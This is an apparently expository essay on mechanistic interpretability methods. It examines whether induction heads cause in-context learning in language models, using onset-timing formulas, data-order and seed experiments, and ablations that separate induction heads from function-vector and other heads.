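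Aoyama and colleagues measured this by training small GPT-2 models on 1 billion tokens of web text. They varied the batch size from 4 to 512 with the context length fixed at 1,024, then varied the context length from 4 to 2,048 with the batch size fixed at 16. They also trained some larger models and added six Pythia models, which took the range from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Leaving out the models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, where induction heads never formed, they fitted this formula to 35 models:

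updates at onset = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62),

where B is the batch size, C is the context length and T is about 574,000.

For example, with a batch size of 128 and a context length of 1,024, the formula gives an onset of 574,000 / (128^0.37 × 1,024^0.62) ≈ 574,000 / (6.0 × 73.5), or about 1,300 updates. At 131,072 tokens per update, that is about 170 million tokens. Doubling the batch size to 256 reduces the number of updates by 23%, to about 1,000, but raises the number of tokens by 55%, to about 263 million. So induction heads don't form after a fixed number of updates or tokens.

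The predicted and observed onsets, counted in tokens, correlate at 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because both quantities include the number of tokens per update, which varies greatly between runs. A stricter test is to fit the formula to 80% of the models and predict the onset in updates for the rest. In five such tests, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

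In the six configurations that Aoyama and colleagues repeated with different seeds, the standard deviation was only about 2% to 16% of the onset, but the formula's errors were larger. At a batch size of 128 and context length of 1,024, the formula predicted 1,300 updates, and the average onset was about 970. At a batch size of 16 and context length of 2,048, it predicted about 1,820, and the average was about 2,870. A researcher can use the formula to decide where to save extra checkpoints, but it is not accurate enough to replace a measured onset when the question is which of two curves rose first.

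Model size made no detectable difference to the onset (p = 0.97). Olsson and colleagues observed similar onsets across model sizes, but their models had the same context length and, early in training, the same number of tokens per update, so the formula would predict this. Their result shows that the phase change is reliable under those settings, but not that the schedule has no effect on when it happens.

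The formula also allows a rough check on warmup in those models. With 8,192-token contexts and about 128 sequences per update, it predicts that induction heads begin to form at around 0.37 billion tokens, well before the observed window of 1 to 3 billion. The runs that supplied most of the data for the fit had a warmup of only 10 million tokens. If the change needs the equivalent of 0.37 billion tokens at the peak learning rate, a linear warmup over 1.5 billion tokens would delay it to about 1.06 billion, close to the start of the window.

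This match could be a coincidence. The models in the two studies had different architectures and may have had different peak learning rates, and a context of 8,192 tokens is four times the longest in the fit. Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that induction heads form later again when the context gets very long, perhaps because there are more tokens to search through. This could explain the delay even if warmup had no effect. Still, the calculation makes warmup a serious candidate for explaining part of the timing in the standard case.

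The formula can't settle this, because Aoyama and colleagues never varied warmup by itself. Every GPT-2 run used the same peak learning rate and warmed up for 1% of its steps. Under the cumulative rule, a 10-million-token warmup delays each onset by 5 million tokens. That is about a quarter of the predicted onset at a batch size of 4, but about 1% at a batch size of 512. The Pythia models have the largest batches in the fit and a far longer warmup. Some of the formula's batch-size effect may therefore be due to warmup.

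Batch size also affects how far apart in training the circuit and the capability appear. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula to the onset of the model's accuracy at completing repeated random sequences, and found that it depended more strongly on batch size than the onset of prefix matching did. With a context length of 1,024, their two fits imply that accuracy needs about 3.2 times as many updates as prefix matching to start rising at a batch size of 16, but only twice as many at 128. At a batch size of 512, accuracy barely improved, although the correct token's average rank improved abruptly. A researcher who measured only accuracy would have thought that the heads had formed without affecting the model's behaviour.

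### How repetition in the data changes the rise

A longer context puts more tokens in each update, but it also contains more repeated pairs of tokens, which induction heads exploit. To separate the two effects, Aoyama and colleagues held batch size and context length fixed and varied the share of training sequences that contained a repeated pair. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply (rank correlation 0.93, p = 0.002) but had no detectable effect on the onset (−0.64, p = 0.12).

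They concluded that tokens per update determine when the rise begins, while repetition determines how steep it is. The claim about when the rise begins is less certain. A correlation of −0.64 is not small, and with so few settings, a real effect on the onset could have failed to reach significance. The result also depends on their choice to date the onset by the bend at the start of the rise. Under a fixed threshold, a flatter curve crosses the threshold later even if it bends at the same point, so the same runs could appear to have different onsets.

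With too little repetition, the heads don't form at all. Aoyama and colleagues also generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of real text, controlling how often a token had already appeared in the sequence (frequency) and how often it was followed by the same token as last time (reliability). Across 60 models, reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. Heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with the values swapped, although 9% of tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases.

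They summarised the boundary as reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378). If half of all tokens have appeared before, induction heads need a reliability of about 0.20. This boundary doesn't directly apply to natural text. In 1,024-token stretches of their web text, frequency is about 0.46 and reliability is only 0.14, below the boundary, but induction heads still form readily.

In a third set of experiments, they built artificial languages. Repetition alone did not produce heads when each token was otherwise independent of the one before it, at least when they measured them by prefix matching. Other properties mattered only close to the boundary. With little repetition, heads formed only in the language that had word-like categories and, as in natural languages, a few very common tokens alongside many rare ones.

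These results suggest that a timing study can separate schedule from data by changing the batch size to shift the onset while keeping the text the same. However, batch size also affects how well the model trains. When Aoyama and colleagues increased it at a fixed number of training tokens, induction heads kept forming in fewer updates, but the final loss improved only up to a batch size of 64 and then got worse. Comparing the models' final capability scores would therefore mix up the effect of earlier heads with the effect of less effective training, so the study should compare onsets instead.

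### What each result would mean

A schedule test is useful only if the expected shift is much larger than the gap between checkpoints. In the small models of Olsson and colleagues, cutting warmup from 1.5 billion tokens to 0.15 billion should move a change from 1.75 billion tokens to about 1.08 billion, which is more than 13 checkpoints if one is saved every 50 million tokens. If warmup were only halved and checkpoints were saved at doubling intervals, a null result would be almost uninformative.

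| Result of changing the schedule | What it means |
|---|---|
| Neither onset moves | This part of the schedule did not set either date, if the test could have detected the expected shift. |
| Both move by the same amount | Neither onset is tied to a fixed step or token count. The circuit may cause the capability, or both may depend on the same earlier change. |
| Both move, by different amounts | The exact coincidence in the original run depended on its schedule. The order of the onsets under each schedule becomes the important evidence. |
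| Only the circuit moves | If it now forms after the capability rises, it did not cause that rise in the new run. |
| Only the capability moves | Something other than the circuit's formation limits when the capability appears, though the capability may still need the circuit. |

People are most likely to overread the second result. If induction heads and in-context learning both appear 0.6 billion tokens earlier with a shorter warmup, that rules out two separate processes that each happen to take a fixed number of tokens, but not a common cause that depends on the learning rate. For example, if the network first has to learn to compose its layers, and a shorter warmup lets it do so earlier, then everything that relies on composition will appear earlier too.

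The evidence that a circuit causes a capability is stronger if the two still appear at the same time under changes to different parts of training, such as warmup, batch size and the learning rate of a single component. Two processes that respond to warmup in the same way may respond differently to batch size, so each additional change could reveal a difference in timing. A common cause could still explain the match in every test, because any setting that changes when the cause occurs will also change when both of its effects appear.

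## Ruling out the order of the training data

A circuit and a capability may still appear at the same time after a researcher has varied the warmup and the batch size. If every run used the same documents in the same order, something in that order could have caused both.

### How the order could matter

Copying earlier text helps a model predict repetitive documents, such as price lists or software licences, so a long run of them could speed up the formation of induction heads. The same documents might also teach the model how lists are laid out, which would lower its loss late in a text even without those heads. Similarly, if computer code enters the mixture at 2 billion tokens, the model may learn to close brackets and to copy variable names in the same stretch of training. Even one unusual batch can produce a large update that changes several components.

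Thorough shuffling makes long runs of similar data unlikely. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models on about 128 sequences per update, and roughly 10% of the data was Python code. If we treat each sequence as an independent draw, the share of code in one update would usually fall between 5% and 15%. Over the 50 updates between checkpoints, it would usually fall between 9.2% and 10.8%. So chance could produce an unusual batch, but not an increase in code that lasts for a billion tokens. The confound is more serious when developers train on sources one after another, or when very long documents fill many neighbouring sequences.

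An unusual block of text in the training data would also tend to trigger changes at a fixed token count. In the models that Aoyama and colleagues trained, the token count at onset varied with batch size, so a single block is a poor explanation for the onset.

### Many models, few data orders

Olsson and colleagues used a single data order for each dataset. They trained most of the small models on one mixture, the large models on an improved version of it, and some reruns on a set of internet books. The 34 runs therefore share at most three data orders.

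The figure of 1 in 7.5 million for six accidental matches, at 1 in 14 each, assumed independent runs. To see how much a shared order matters, let q be the probability that the shared data order, or the shared schedule, makes two unrelated changes coincide in every run. If the matches are otherwise independent, the chance of getting all six is

q + (1 − q)(1/14)^6.

If q is 1%, the total probability is also about 1%, roughly 75,000 times the probability for independent runs. Training a hundred more models on the same order would not bring it below 1%. Adding a second, independently chosen order could lower it to about 1 in 10,000, because the coincidence would have to occur by chance under both orders. This holds only if the schedule did not cause the coincidence.

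Pythia has the same limitation. According to the Pythia documentation reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, all eight model sizes were trained on exactly the same data in the same order. If a circuit appears at the same step in all of them, that is good evidence that size doesn't set the timing, but the eight models aren't independent tests of why the circuit and a capability appear at the same time.

### The rerun on internet books

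Olsson and colleagues checked this directly by retraining small models, both with and without MLPs, on internet books alone. The phase change developed "in the same way". The original mixture also contained web pages, code and several smaller sources, so the phase change doesn't depend on code, web pages or a new source arriving partway through, and it didn't require any particular block of the original sequence.

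The rerun changed both the content and the order of the data. If the phase change had moved, it would have been unclear which of the two was responsible. The phase change stayed much the same, so other gaps matter more. The book-trained models again shared one data order, none of them was large, and their warmup still overlapped with the phase change. Books also often repeat names and phrases. If repetition separately causes induction heads and some other way of using earlier text to form, we would expect the two to appear together in models trained on books as well.

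### Crossing initialisations with data orders

Separate training runs usually start from different random weights, so a researcher who changes the data order also has to control for the initialisation. The cleanest way is to train every combination of initial weights and data order. Three of each make nine runs, all on the same schedule. In this invented example, each entry is the onset of the circuit in billions of tokens.

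| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights A | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Initial weights B | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Initial weights C | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The column averages range from 1.2 to 1.9, while the row averages range only from 1.5 to 1.6, so the onset follows the data order. If only the row averages differed, it would follow the initial weights. If all nine onsets were about equal, the timing would have to come from something the runs share, such as the schedule, the architecture or the overall make-up of the text. A data order could also matter only for some initial weights, in which case individual cells would fit neither pattern. Noise could have the same effect, so the researcher should rerun at least some cells with nothing changed.

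The capability's onset and the gap between the two onsets each need their own table. If the circuit's onset changes with the data order and the capability's does not, their exact coincidence in the original run was due to that run's data order. If both onsets change with the order and the gap stays constant, the circuit may cause the capability, or the same text may trigger both.

The researcher has to search all the heads again in each run, because the circuit may form somewhere else. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) describes three training runs of a model with 144 attention heads. All three started from the same random weights except for the token embeddings, and no two had an induction head in the same position. The runs also differed in data order and in tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), so the result doesn't show which change moved the heads. *Invariant Learning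 Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports an effect of initial weights in a toy transformer with three layers and one head per layer. Three different induction circuits are possible in that model, and the size of certain initial weights influences which one forms.

### What repeated pretraining runs show

The main public evidence is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). *PolyPythias* adds 45 training runs to five from the original Pythia suite, which gives ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Each seed changes the initial weights and the data order together. It also changes the contents of the training sequences, because the training code shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences.

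Most task scores that rose above chance began to do so around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, regardless of the seed. To look for phases inside the models, van der Wal and colleagues computed 14 statistics of each checkpoint's weights and fitted a hidden Markov model to them, which sorted the checkpoints into five states. The table gives the average step of the first and last state changes, with the standard deviation across seeds.

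| Parameters | First change (step) | Last change (step) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 ± 700 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31 million | 7,000 ± 700 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
| 70 million | 6,000 ± 600 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160 million | 2,000 ± 0 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410 million, without two outliers | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

When two factors vary together and the timing barely changes, we can usually conclude that neither affects it much, even without separating them. For the four smaller sizes, this is good evidence that the broad phases of training don't depend on a particular data order. It is weaker evidence about induction heads, because the states describe the weights as a whole. At 160 million parameters, the spread is zero because every seed changed state at the same checkpoint. Checkpoints at that stage are 1,000 steps apart, so the actual changes could be up to 2 billion tokens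 apart, about the length of the whole phase change in the small models of Olsson and colleagues. The seeds also share the same warmup, so their agreement can't rule out that the schedule sets the timing.

At 410 million parameters, the first change varied widely even without the two outliers, seeds 3 and 4, and van der Wal and colleagues didn't determine why. Both outliers had sudden spikes in training loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. Their weight statistics diverged from those of normal runs well before their scores dropped. Because each seed sets both the data order and the initial weights, we can't tell from these runs which one led to the failure.

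Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, timed a component of the induction circuit directly. Across nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, attention to the previous token rose sharply between about steps 512 and 2,000, though the heads responsible formed in different layers. Each run had only 16 checkpoints, roughly a factor of two apart in that range, so the result rules out large shifts between seeds but not a shift of 20%. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) likewise reports that the boundaries between stages differed slightly across four seeds of a small language model.

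Finer comparisons need checkpoints saved closer together. *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* is a rerun that saved the model every 50 steps, because the released checkpoints were too far apart to follow an early dip in performance on one task. It covers only one seed, so Stanford CRFM's GPT-2 models, which have several seeds and closely spaced early checkpoints, would be better for measuring how much the gap between two onsets varies across seeds.

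### The attempt to separate order from initialisation

The PolyPythias collection also includes six 160-million-parameter models intended to separate the effects of data order and initial weights. According to the release page for EleutherAI's *PolyPythias*, three "data-seed" models differ from the original only in data order, and three "weight-seed" models differ only in initial weights. Together with the original and the first three ordinary seeds, these would have covered ten of the sixteen combinations of four data orders and four sets of initial weights.

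Despite their name, the weight-seed models share their initialisation with the original model, as well as their data order. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared the saved weights and found that these models had different random weights at step 0 but exactly the original model's weights at step 1, so something had reset them before learning began. The data-seed models do vary only the data order, but their orders don't match those of the ordinary seeds, although the release claimed they did. The crossed design therefore fails for the data-seed models too.

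This affects work that relied on the labels. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used these models to study how different types of training text contribute over time, and suggested that the pattern may be somewhat more sensitive to data order than to initialisation. That may be true, but the comparison can't show it, because the initialisation never varied.

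The faulty models are still useful as a measure of noise. The only trace of the reset was a gradient from the discarded weights, which remained in the optimiser's running averages of past gradients. By the end of training, that small difference had moved the models about as far from the original, in weight distance, as a new data order did. Tang and colleagues also reran the original with the same seed and code on 8 graphics processors instead of 32. They measured how close two models were by how easily one picked up the other's preferences from unrelated number sequences. By that measure, the rerun was no closer to the original than a model trained on a different order. A difference between two runs with different data orders is therefore weak evidence that the order caused it, unless it exceeds the difference between two runs with the same order.

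Tang and colleagues have since trained models with new initial weights and the original data order, but they studied how preferences pass between models and did not measure when induction heads formed. As far as I can tell, nobody has yet published a fully crossed experiment on when induction heads and in-context learning appear.

### Loss spikes and the swap test

Loss spikes show why a block of data may matter in one run and not in another. Chowdhery and colleagues (2022), in *PaLM*, described about 20 spikes while training a large Google language model. Each time, they restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped a few hundred batches, and the loss did not spike again at that point. But the same batches caused no spike when they trained on them from a different, earlier checkpoint. They concluded that a spike needs both particular batches and a particular state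 of the network.

Later cases fit this view, though nobody has traced them to specific batches. Olsson and colleagues list only one spike, in their six-layer model with MLPs, although other models were trained on the same text in the same order. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model had a severe spike late in training when it was trained in one 16-bit number format, so its developers trained it in another, according to the documentation on Ecosyste.ms. The data order alone can't explain a spike that depends on the model or on how the computer rounds numbers.

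Suppose the circuit and the capability both appeared at 2.5 billion tokens, just after a block of repetitive documents. A researcher can test whether the block triggered either onset by moving it elsewhere in the training order.

- Restore the checkpoint from just before the block, including the optimiser's running averages.
- Exchange the block with an ordinary one of the same length from around 6 billion tokens, and continue with the original learning rate at every step.
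- In a control branch, exchange two ordinary blocks, to see how far the onsets move by chance.

If both onsets stay near 2.5 billion, neither depended on the block. If they move to 3 billion, the block sped up changes that would have happened anyway. If they move to 6 billion, the block was probably the trigger. If only the circuit's onset moves, the circuit wasn't needed for the capability's first rise.

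If moving a block of training data shifts the onset of both the circuit and the capability, the researcher can split the block and move its parts separately. Suppose the block contains price lists and bilingual dictionaries. If the circuit's onset moves with the price lists and the capability's moves with the dictionaries, different kinds of text caused the two changes. If both move with the price lists, the circuit may cause the capability, or training on the price lists may produce each independently. Further reordering won't easily distinguish these explanations.

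Moving a block earlier is less informative than moving it later, because the network may not yet be able to learn from it. A block that has no effect when moved earlier could still have been the trigger at its original position. The swap test is also narrower in scope than the crossed design. Biderman and colleagues distinguish the effect of reshuffling the data and retraining from the effect of particular examples on one actual run. A block could have triggered the onset in one run even if induction heads form at nearly the same time under most other orders.

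Influence estimates, which approximate how learning from one piece of text affects predictions on another, can help choose the block. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports that, in a small transformer with frequent checkpoints, the influence between repeated tokens began to grow just after the induction score started to rise. This is a reason to suspect repeated text, but the new heads could have caused the influence to grow.

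### Planned changes to the mixture late in training

Shuffling doesn't help when developers change the data mixture on purpose. They often add more mathematics, code or carefully selected text near the end of training, just as they lower the learning rate. If a circuit and a capability both jump at that point, either change could be the cause, and comparing seeds won't distinguish between them if every run uses the same schedule.

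The researcher can train four branches from one checkpoint, one for each combination of data mixture (old or new) and learning rate (constant or falling). The scores below are invented accuracies on mathematics problems after each branch has trained on the same number of additional tokens.

| | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old mixture | 20% | 26% |
| New mixture | 24% | 38% |

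The new mixture alone adds 4 points and the falling learning rate alone adds 6, but together they add 18. The extra 8 points come from the combination, perhaps because the model retains more of the new material when its weights are settling. Testing only the mixture or only the learning rate would miss this effect.

The circuit score needs to be measured in the same four branches. If the score jumps only with the new mixture, but the capability rises just as much with the old mixture and a falling learning rate, the new circuit can't explain that rise. If the score and the capability both jump only in the branch with both changes, their shared timing is stronger evidence of a causal link, but the model could still be learning the two separately from the new text.

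The branches must also follow the learning rate schedule the researcher intended. Tang and colleagues found that two versions of the Pythia training code follow different schedules under the same nominal settings. The older version reaches its minimum rate at about step 115,000 and stays there, while the newer one keeps lowering the rate until step 143,000, so its cumulative learning rate is about 6% higher. A researcher who compared an old run with a new one on different data could easily mistake an effect of the schedule for an effect of the data.

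## Listing the other components that form in the same window

Even if neither the schedule nor the data order explains the shared timing, other components may be forming at the same time as the circuit. Barez and colleagues note that such changes cluster in time, with several kinds of attention head specialising in the same stretch of training. Any of them could be producing some or all of the new capability.

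### Why the curves can't divide the credit

Suppose circuits A and B both form in the window, and the capability is a weighted sum of their strengths:

capability = a × A + b × B.

The table shows the capability that three pairs of weights predict in two invented runs. Every quantity is a percentage of its final value. The circuits form together in run 1, but B lags behind in run 2.

| Weights (a, b) | Run 1, A = 10, B = 10 | Run 1, A = 50, B = 50 | Run 1, A = 90, B = 90 | Run 2, A = 50, B = 20 |
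|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 10 | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 10 | 50 | 90 | 35 |
| 0 and 1 | 10 | 50 | 90 | 20 |

If the capability in run 1 goes from 10 to 50 to 90, all three pairs fit perfectly, as does any other pair that adds up to 1. More checkpoints from run 1 wouldn't help, because A and B would be equal at those too. Run 2 separates the three pairs, but it wouldn't show whether B alone produces the capability or whether the capability needs both circuits and is limited by the weaker one, since both hypotheses predict 20. We would need a run in which A lags to distinguish them.

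Real curves are never identical, but when they are very similar, the components' effects are still hard to separate. In an ordinary regression on both scores, a correlation of r between them multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − r²). At r = 0.99, a researcher would need about 50 times as many independent observations to get the same precision as with uncorrelated scores, and checkpoints from a single run aren't independent.

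For large models, Olsson and colleagues thought the most compelling alternative to their explanation was that all composition heads (heads that rely on the output of earlier heads) might form during the phase change. If a model has many that aren't induction heads, these could then together account for more of the gain in in-context learning than the induction heads do.

Olsson and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that the mechanism differs in large models. Small and large models go through the same phase change, with about the same rise in the in-context learning score, and it would be odd for a different mechanism not to show up in any of the measurements. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because different mixtures of components can produce the same rise. In small attention-only models, they could check by removing heads, and found that almost all the in-context learning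 came from induction heads. They have no such check for the large models, where a different mechanism is most plausible.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt tried to divide the credit between induction heads and function-vector heads. They studied seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B, and gave every attention head two scores:

- The induction score is the prefix-matching score, measured on 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again and averaged over 1,000 such sequences.
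- For the function-vector score, they recorded the head's average output on prompts with ten correct examples of a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples and substituted that average for the head's own output. The score is how much this raises the probability of the correct answer.

The induction heads were the top 2% of heads by induction score, and the function-vector heads were the top 2% by function-vector score. Each group had about 20 heads in the largest Pythia model but only one in the smallest. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. The scores were still correlated. In most models, the typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the typical induction head ranked similarly high for function-vector score.

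This correlation can make ablation results misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, by replacing their outputs with averages, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. But some of the removed induction heads also had high function-vector scores. So Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. They scored function-vector heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others.

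| Measure | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot accuracy | At 70 million parameters, both kinds of head matter about equally | Above 1 billion, removing induction heads does about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads does much more |
| In-context learning score | Below 160 million, removing either kind does no more harm than removing random heads | Above 345 million, induction heads matter more, but the difference shrinks with size |

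The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because their score measures an effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score measures only attention on random tokens. Using separate tasks doesn't remove that advantage, but the advantage can't explain why removing induction heads from the larger models did so little harm. Exclusion also leaves intact the heads that score highly on both measures, so it can't show which of their two functions mattered.

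These ablations were all on finished models. To see how the heads developed, Yin and Steinhardt scored them at eight checkpoints in each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, and then levelled off or weakened slightly. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens, and kept getting stronger until training ended at step 143,000. Few-shot accuracy started to rise at about the time the induction heads appeared and kept rising gradually.

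Few-shot accuracy began to improve long before function-vector heads, which matter most for it in the finished model, were detectable. Induction heads may have produced the early improvement, with function-vector heads taking over later. Or function-vector heads may already have been contributing but scored too low to notice. Their score depends on whether later layers can use the head's output, so a head could carry task information before it scores well. In either case, someone who compared only the onsets of induction heads and few-shot accuracy would find a good match, and could wrongly conclude that induction heads are responsible for few-shot learning in the finished model.

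### Stepping stone or companion

The function-vector heads that started out as induction heads had induction scores comparable to those of dedicated induction heads. These scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction.

The one-way change fits their suggestion that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. So does the fact that function-vector heads appear later and in slightly deeper layers. But some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout training, so not all of them started as induction heads.

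Alternatively, the same early wiring could suit both induction and representing tasks, and the heads might have learned to represent tasks even if they had never copied anything. Yin and Steinhardt consider a related idea, that function-vector heads combine induction with another mechanism and their induction scores fall as they take on more functions. However, removing function-vector heads with little induction ability still harmed performance considerably, which is hard to explain if performance depends on the combination.

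Delaying induction heads should also delay function-vector heads if induction is a stepping stone to them, but not if the two merely form in the same window. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports that function-vector heads still developed when the training loss discouraged copying, which counts against the strongest version of the stepping-stone view.

Other heads change roles too. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguished token heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the strongest concept heads had been good at copying single tokens earlier in training. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

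### N-grams and attention sinks

Language models also learn n-gram statistics early in training, such as how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow it. *Phase Transitions in Attention (2026)* connects its theory of how copying heads emerge to a shift from single-token to two-token statistics. If a model stores these statistics in its weights, they should help it predict the 50th and 500th tokens of a text about equally. Learning them could therefore contribute to the bump in the training loss without raising the in-context learning score much.

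A head that counts tokens in the prompt and raises the predicted probability of every earlier token would raise the in-context learning score, because there is more to count by the 500th token. An ordinary one-layer model could do this without the two-layer induction circuit, but its score stayed low in the experiments by Olsson and colleagues. Counting therefore probably explains only a small part of the 0.4 nats that the deeper models gained.

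We can rule out some of the other components by their timing. Many heads eventually put most of their attention on the first token of a text, whatever that token is, a pattern called an attention sink. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked sinks and induction heads in three models with about 1 billion active parameters. In OLMo 1B, the induction circuit had formed by 23 billion tokens, but sinks did not make up half of all heads until 264 billion. In OLMoE, the figures were 20 billion and 419 billion, and the gap could be larger because 20 billion was the earliest checkpoint available. A few sinks existed much earlier, but their spread through the network came too late to explain anything that improved along with induction heads. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) describes specialised heads as emerging in distinct stages, so closely spaced checkpoints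 may let us rule out other candidates in the same way.

### Three circuits for one capability

In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) built a small task in which they could identify several circuits contributing to the same capability. Each prompt contains four labelled examples, followed by a new item for the model to label. The labels in each prompt follow one of three rules. The new item isn't among the examples, so the model can't copy its label and has to infer the rule.

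A two-layer transformer with one head per layer learned the task in three stages, each with a different attention pattern.

| Accuracy | What the model used |
|---|---|
| 30–40% | Only the new item, which leaves it guessing between three rules |
| About 75% | The new item and the example labels, but not which item each label belonged to |
| 100% | The full pairs of items and labels |

The attention patterns changed at the same steps as the accuracy. This is again only evidence from timing, but Minegishi and colleagues also calculated how much accuracy the middle circuit should provide. They used a simpler version of the task with two rules and K classes of item, where each rule gives every class its own label and no two items in a prompt share a class.

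A model that knows both rules has two candidate labels for the new item. The correct one can't appear among the examples, because under the current rule it belongs only to the new item's class. If one of the candidates does appear, the other must be correct. The wrong candidate is among the four example labels with probability 4/(K − 1). Otherwise the model has to guess, so

accuracy = 4/(K − 1) + ½ × [1 − 4/(K − 1)] = ½ + 2/(K − 1).

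This predicts an accuracy of 79% for 8 classes and 56% for 32. When the researchers trained models that could use only the middle circuit's attention pattern, the accuracies matched these predictions almost exactly. Two components can easily form at the same time, but an unrelated component is much less likely to add just the accuracy predicted from the circuit's mechanism, at several values of K.

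With two heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly. One head specialised in using only the new item, while the other came to use the full pairs. The second head's attention still changed abruptly, and at around step 30,000 it had the pattern of the middle circuit. Several circuits can therefore form in parallel while the capability curve stays smooth. This was a tiny model on an artificial task, but a language model has far more heads in which circuits could form in parallel.

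### Scoring every head and splitting the loss

To look for other components that form alongside a circuit in a language model, a researcher can score every attention head for several functions at each checkpoint in the window. Scoring only the heads that matter in the finished model isn't enough. Xu scored all heads for six attention patterns and compared the induction heads present when the circuit formed with those present at the end of training. Of the heads that qualified as induction heads at either time, only about a third qualified at both.

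The researcher can then extend the split between copyable and other tokens by plotting the loss separately for the tokens each component should help predict.

| Component | Where it should help most |
|---|---|
| Induction heads | Tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the text |
| Heads that count earlier tokens | Tokens seen earlier, but after a different token |
| N-gram statistics in the weights | Common phrases, about equally early and late in a text |
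| Function-vector heads | Few-shot answers that don't appear in the prompt |

If the loss falls suddenly only on repeated pairs, counting heads and function-vector heads become less likely explanations. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports roughly this pattern for normally trained models, whose in-context learning score showed no sudden jump on tokens that copying couldn't predict. But splitting the loss doesn't separate two components that improve predictions of the same tokens. For example, a head that tracks grammar might also make a repeated name easier to predict.

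When two components form at about the same time, training with different seeds may separate their onsets. Suppose each onset has a standard deviation of 5% around 1.5 billion tokens, and they vary independently. The gap between them then has a standard deviation of about 106 million tokens, or about two checkpoints if the researcher saves one every 50 million. With ten or more seeds, the researcher could check which component's onset the capability follows. If the two onsets always shift together, more seeds won't separate them, and the researcher has to change something that affects one component more than the other. For instance, reducing repetition in the training text makes induction heads form more gradually and may leave the other component unaffected.

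### Double dissociation

Ablations can separate two components if they produce a double dissociation, in which removing A harms task X but not task Y, and removing B harms Y but not X. The first result alone is weaker evidence, because X might just be the harder task, which almost any damage would harm first.

Feucht and colleagues found a double dissociation between token heads and concept heads. They gave models a list of ten words and the start of a second list, which either repeated the first or gave a translation, synonym or antonym of each word. They also tested lists of random tokens. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7b.

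| Heads removed | Copying random tokens | Translations, synonyms and antonyms | Copying English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token heads | Fails | Little affected | Little affected |
| Concept heads | Little affected | Gets worse | Little affected |

Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but removing token heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9b. The conclusion also depends heavily on the task. Either kind of head is enough to copy English words, so someone who tested only that task would conclude that neither kind matters.

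Yin and Steinhardt's results come close to a double dissociation, because in their models above 345 million parameters, each kind of head mattered more on a different measure. But the difference on the in-context learning score shrinks as models get larger, so the separation is weakest in the largest models, where other composition heads are the greatest concern.

These ablations were on finished models. To find out which component produced the original rise, researchers need to remove components at checkpoints inside the window. Aoyama and Wilcox did this at five checkpoints around the phase change, removing one head at a time to see whether induction heads or grammar-tracking heads affected how well the model predicted human reading times. The results were not consistent across models.

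### Components without a score

A researcher can score only the functions that somebody has already thought of, so the list could omit an unknown type of head or a change in the MLPs that arose in the same window. Even a known circuit may have parts that its usual score misses. Xu found that some early induction heads later stopped passing the induction test and became duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token. Removing them as a group still harmed induction, because finding the earlier copy is one of its steps.

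A researcher can check the list by removing every component on it at a checkpoint just after the rise and measuring how much of the gain remains. If the in-context learning score rose from 0.1 to 0.4 nats and the ablation lowers it to 0.2, the listed components don't account for 0.1 of the 0.3-nat gain. The researcher should also remove the same number of random heads from the same layers to see how much removing any heads would lower the score.

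Another approach is to move the circuit into a network that lacks the other components that formed alongside it. *What Survives the Reset* describes copying an induction circuit from a trained model into one with random weights, along with the previous-token heads and first-layer components that support it. After 30 million words of further training, the circuit alone gave about 80% of the benefit of starting from the whole trained model. That benefit was in general language modelling, but the same method could test in-context learning. The researcher would have to measure in-context learning soon after the transplant, before the new model forms similar components.

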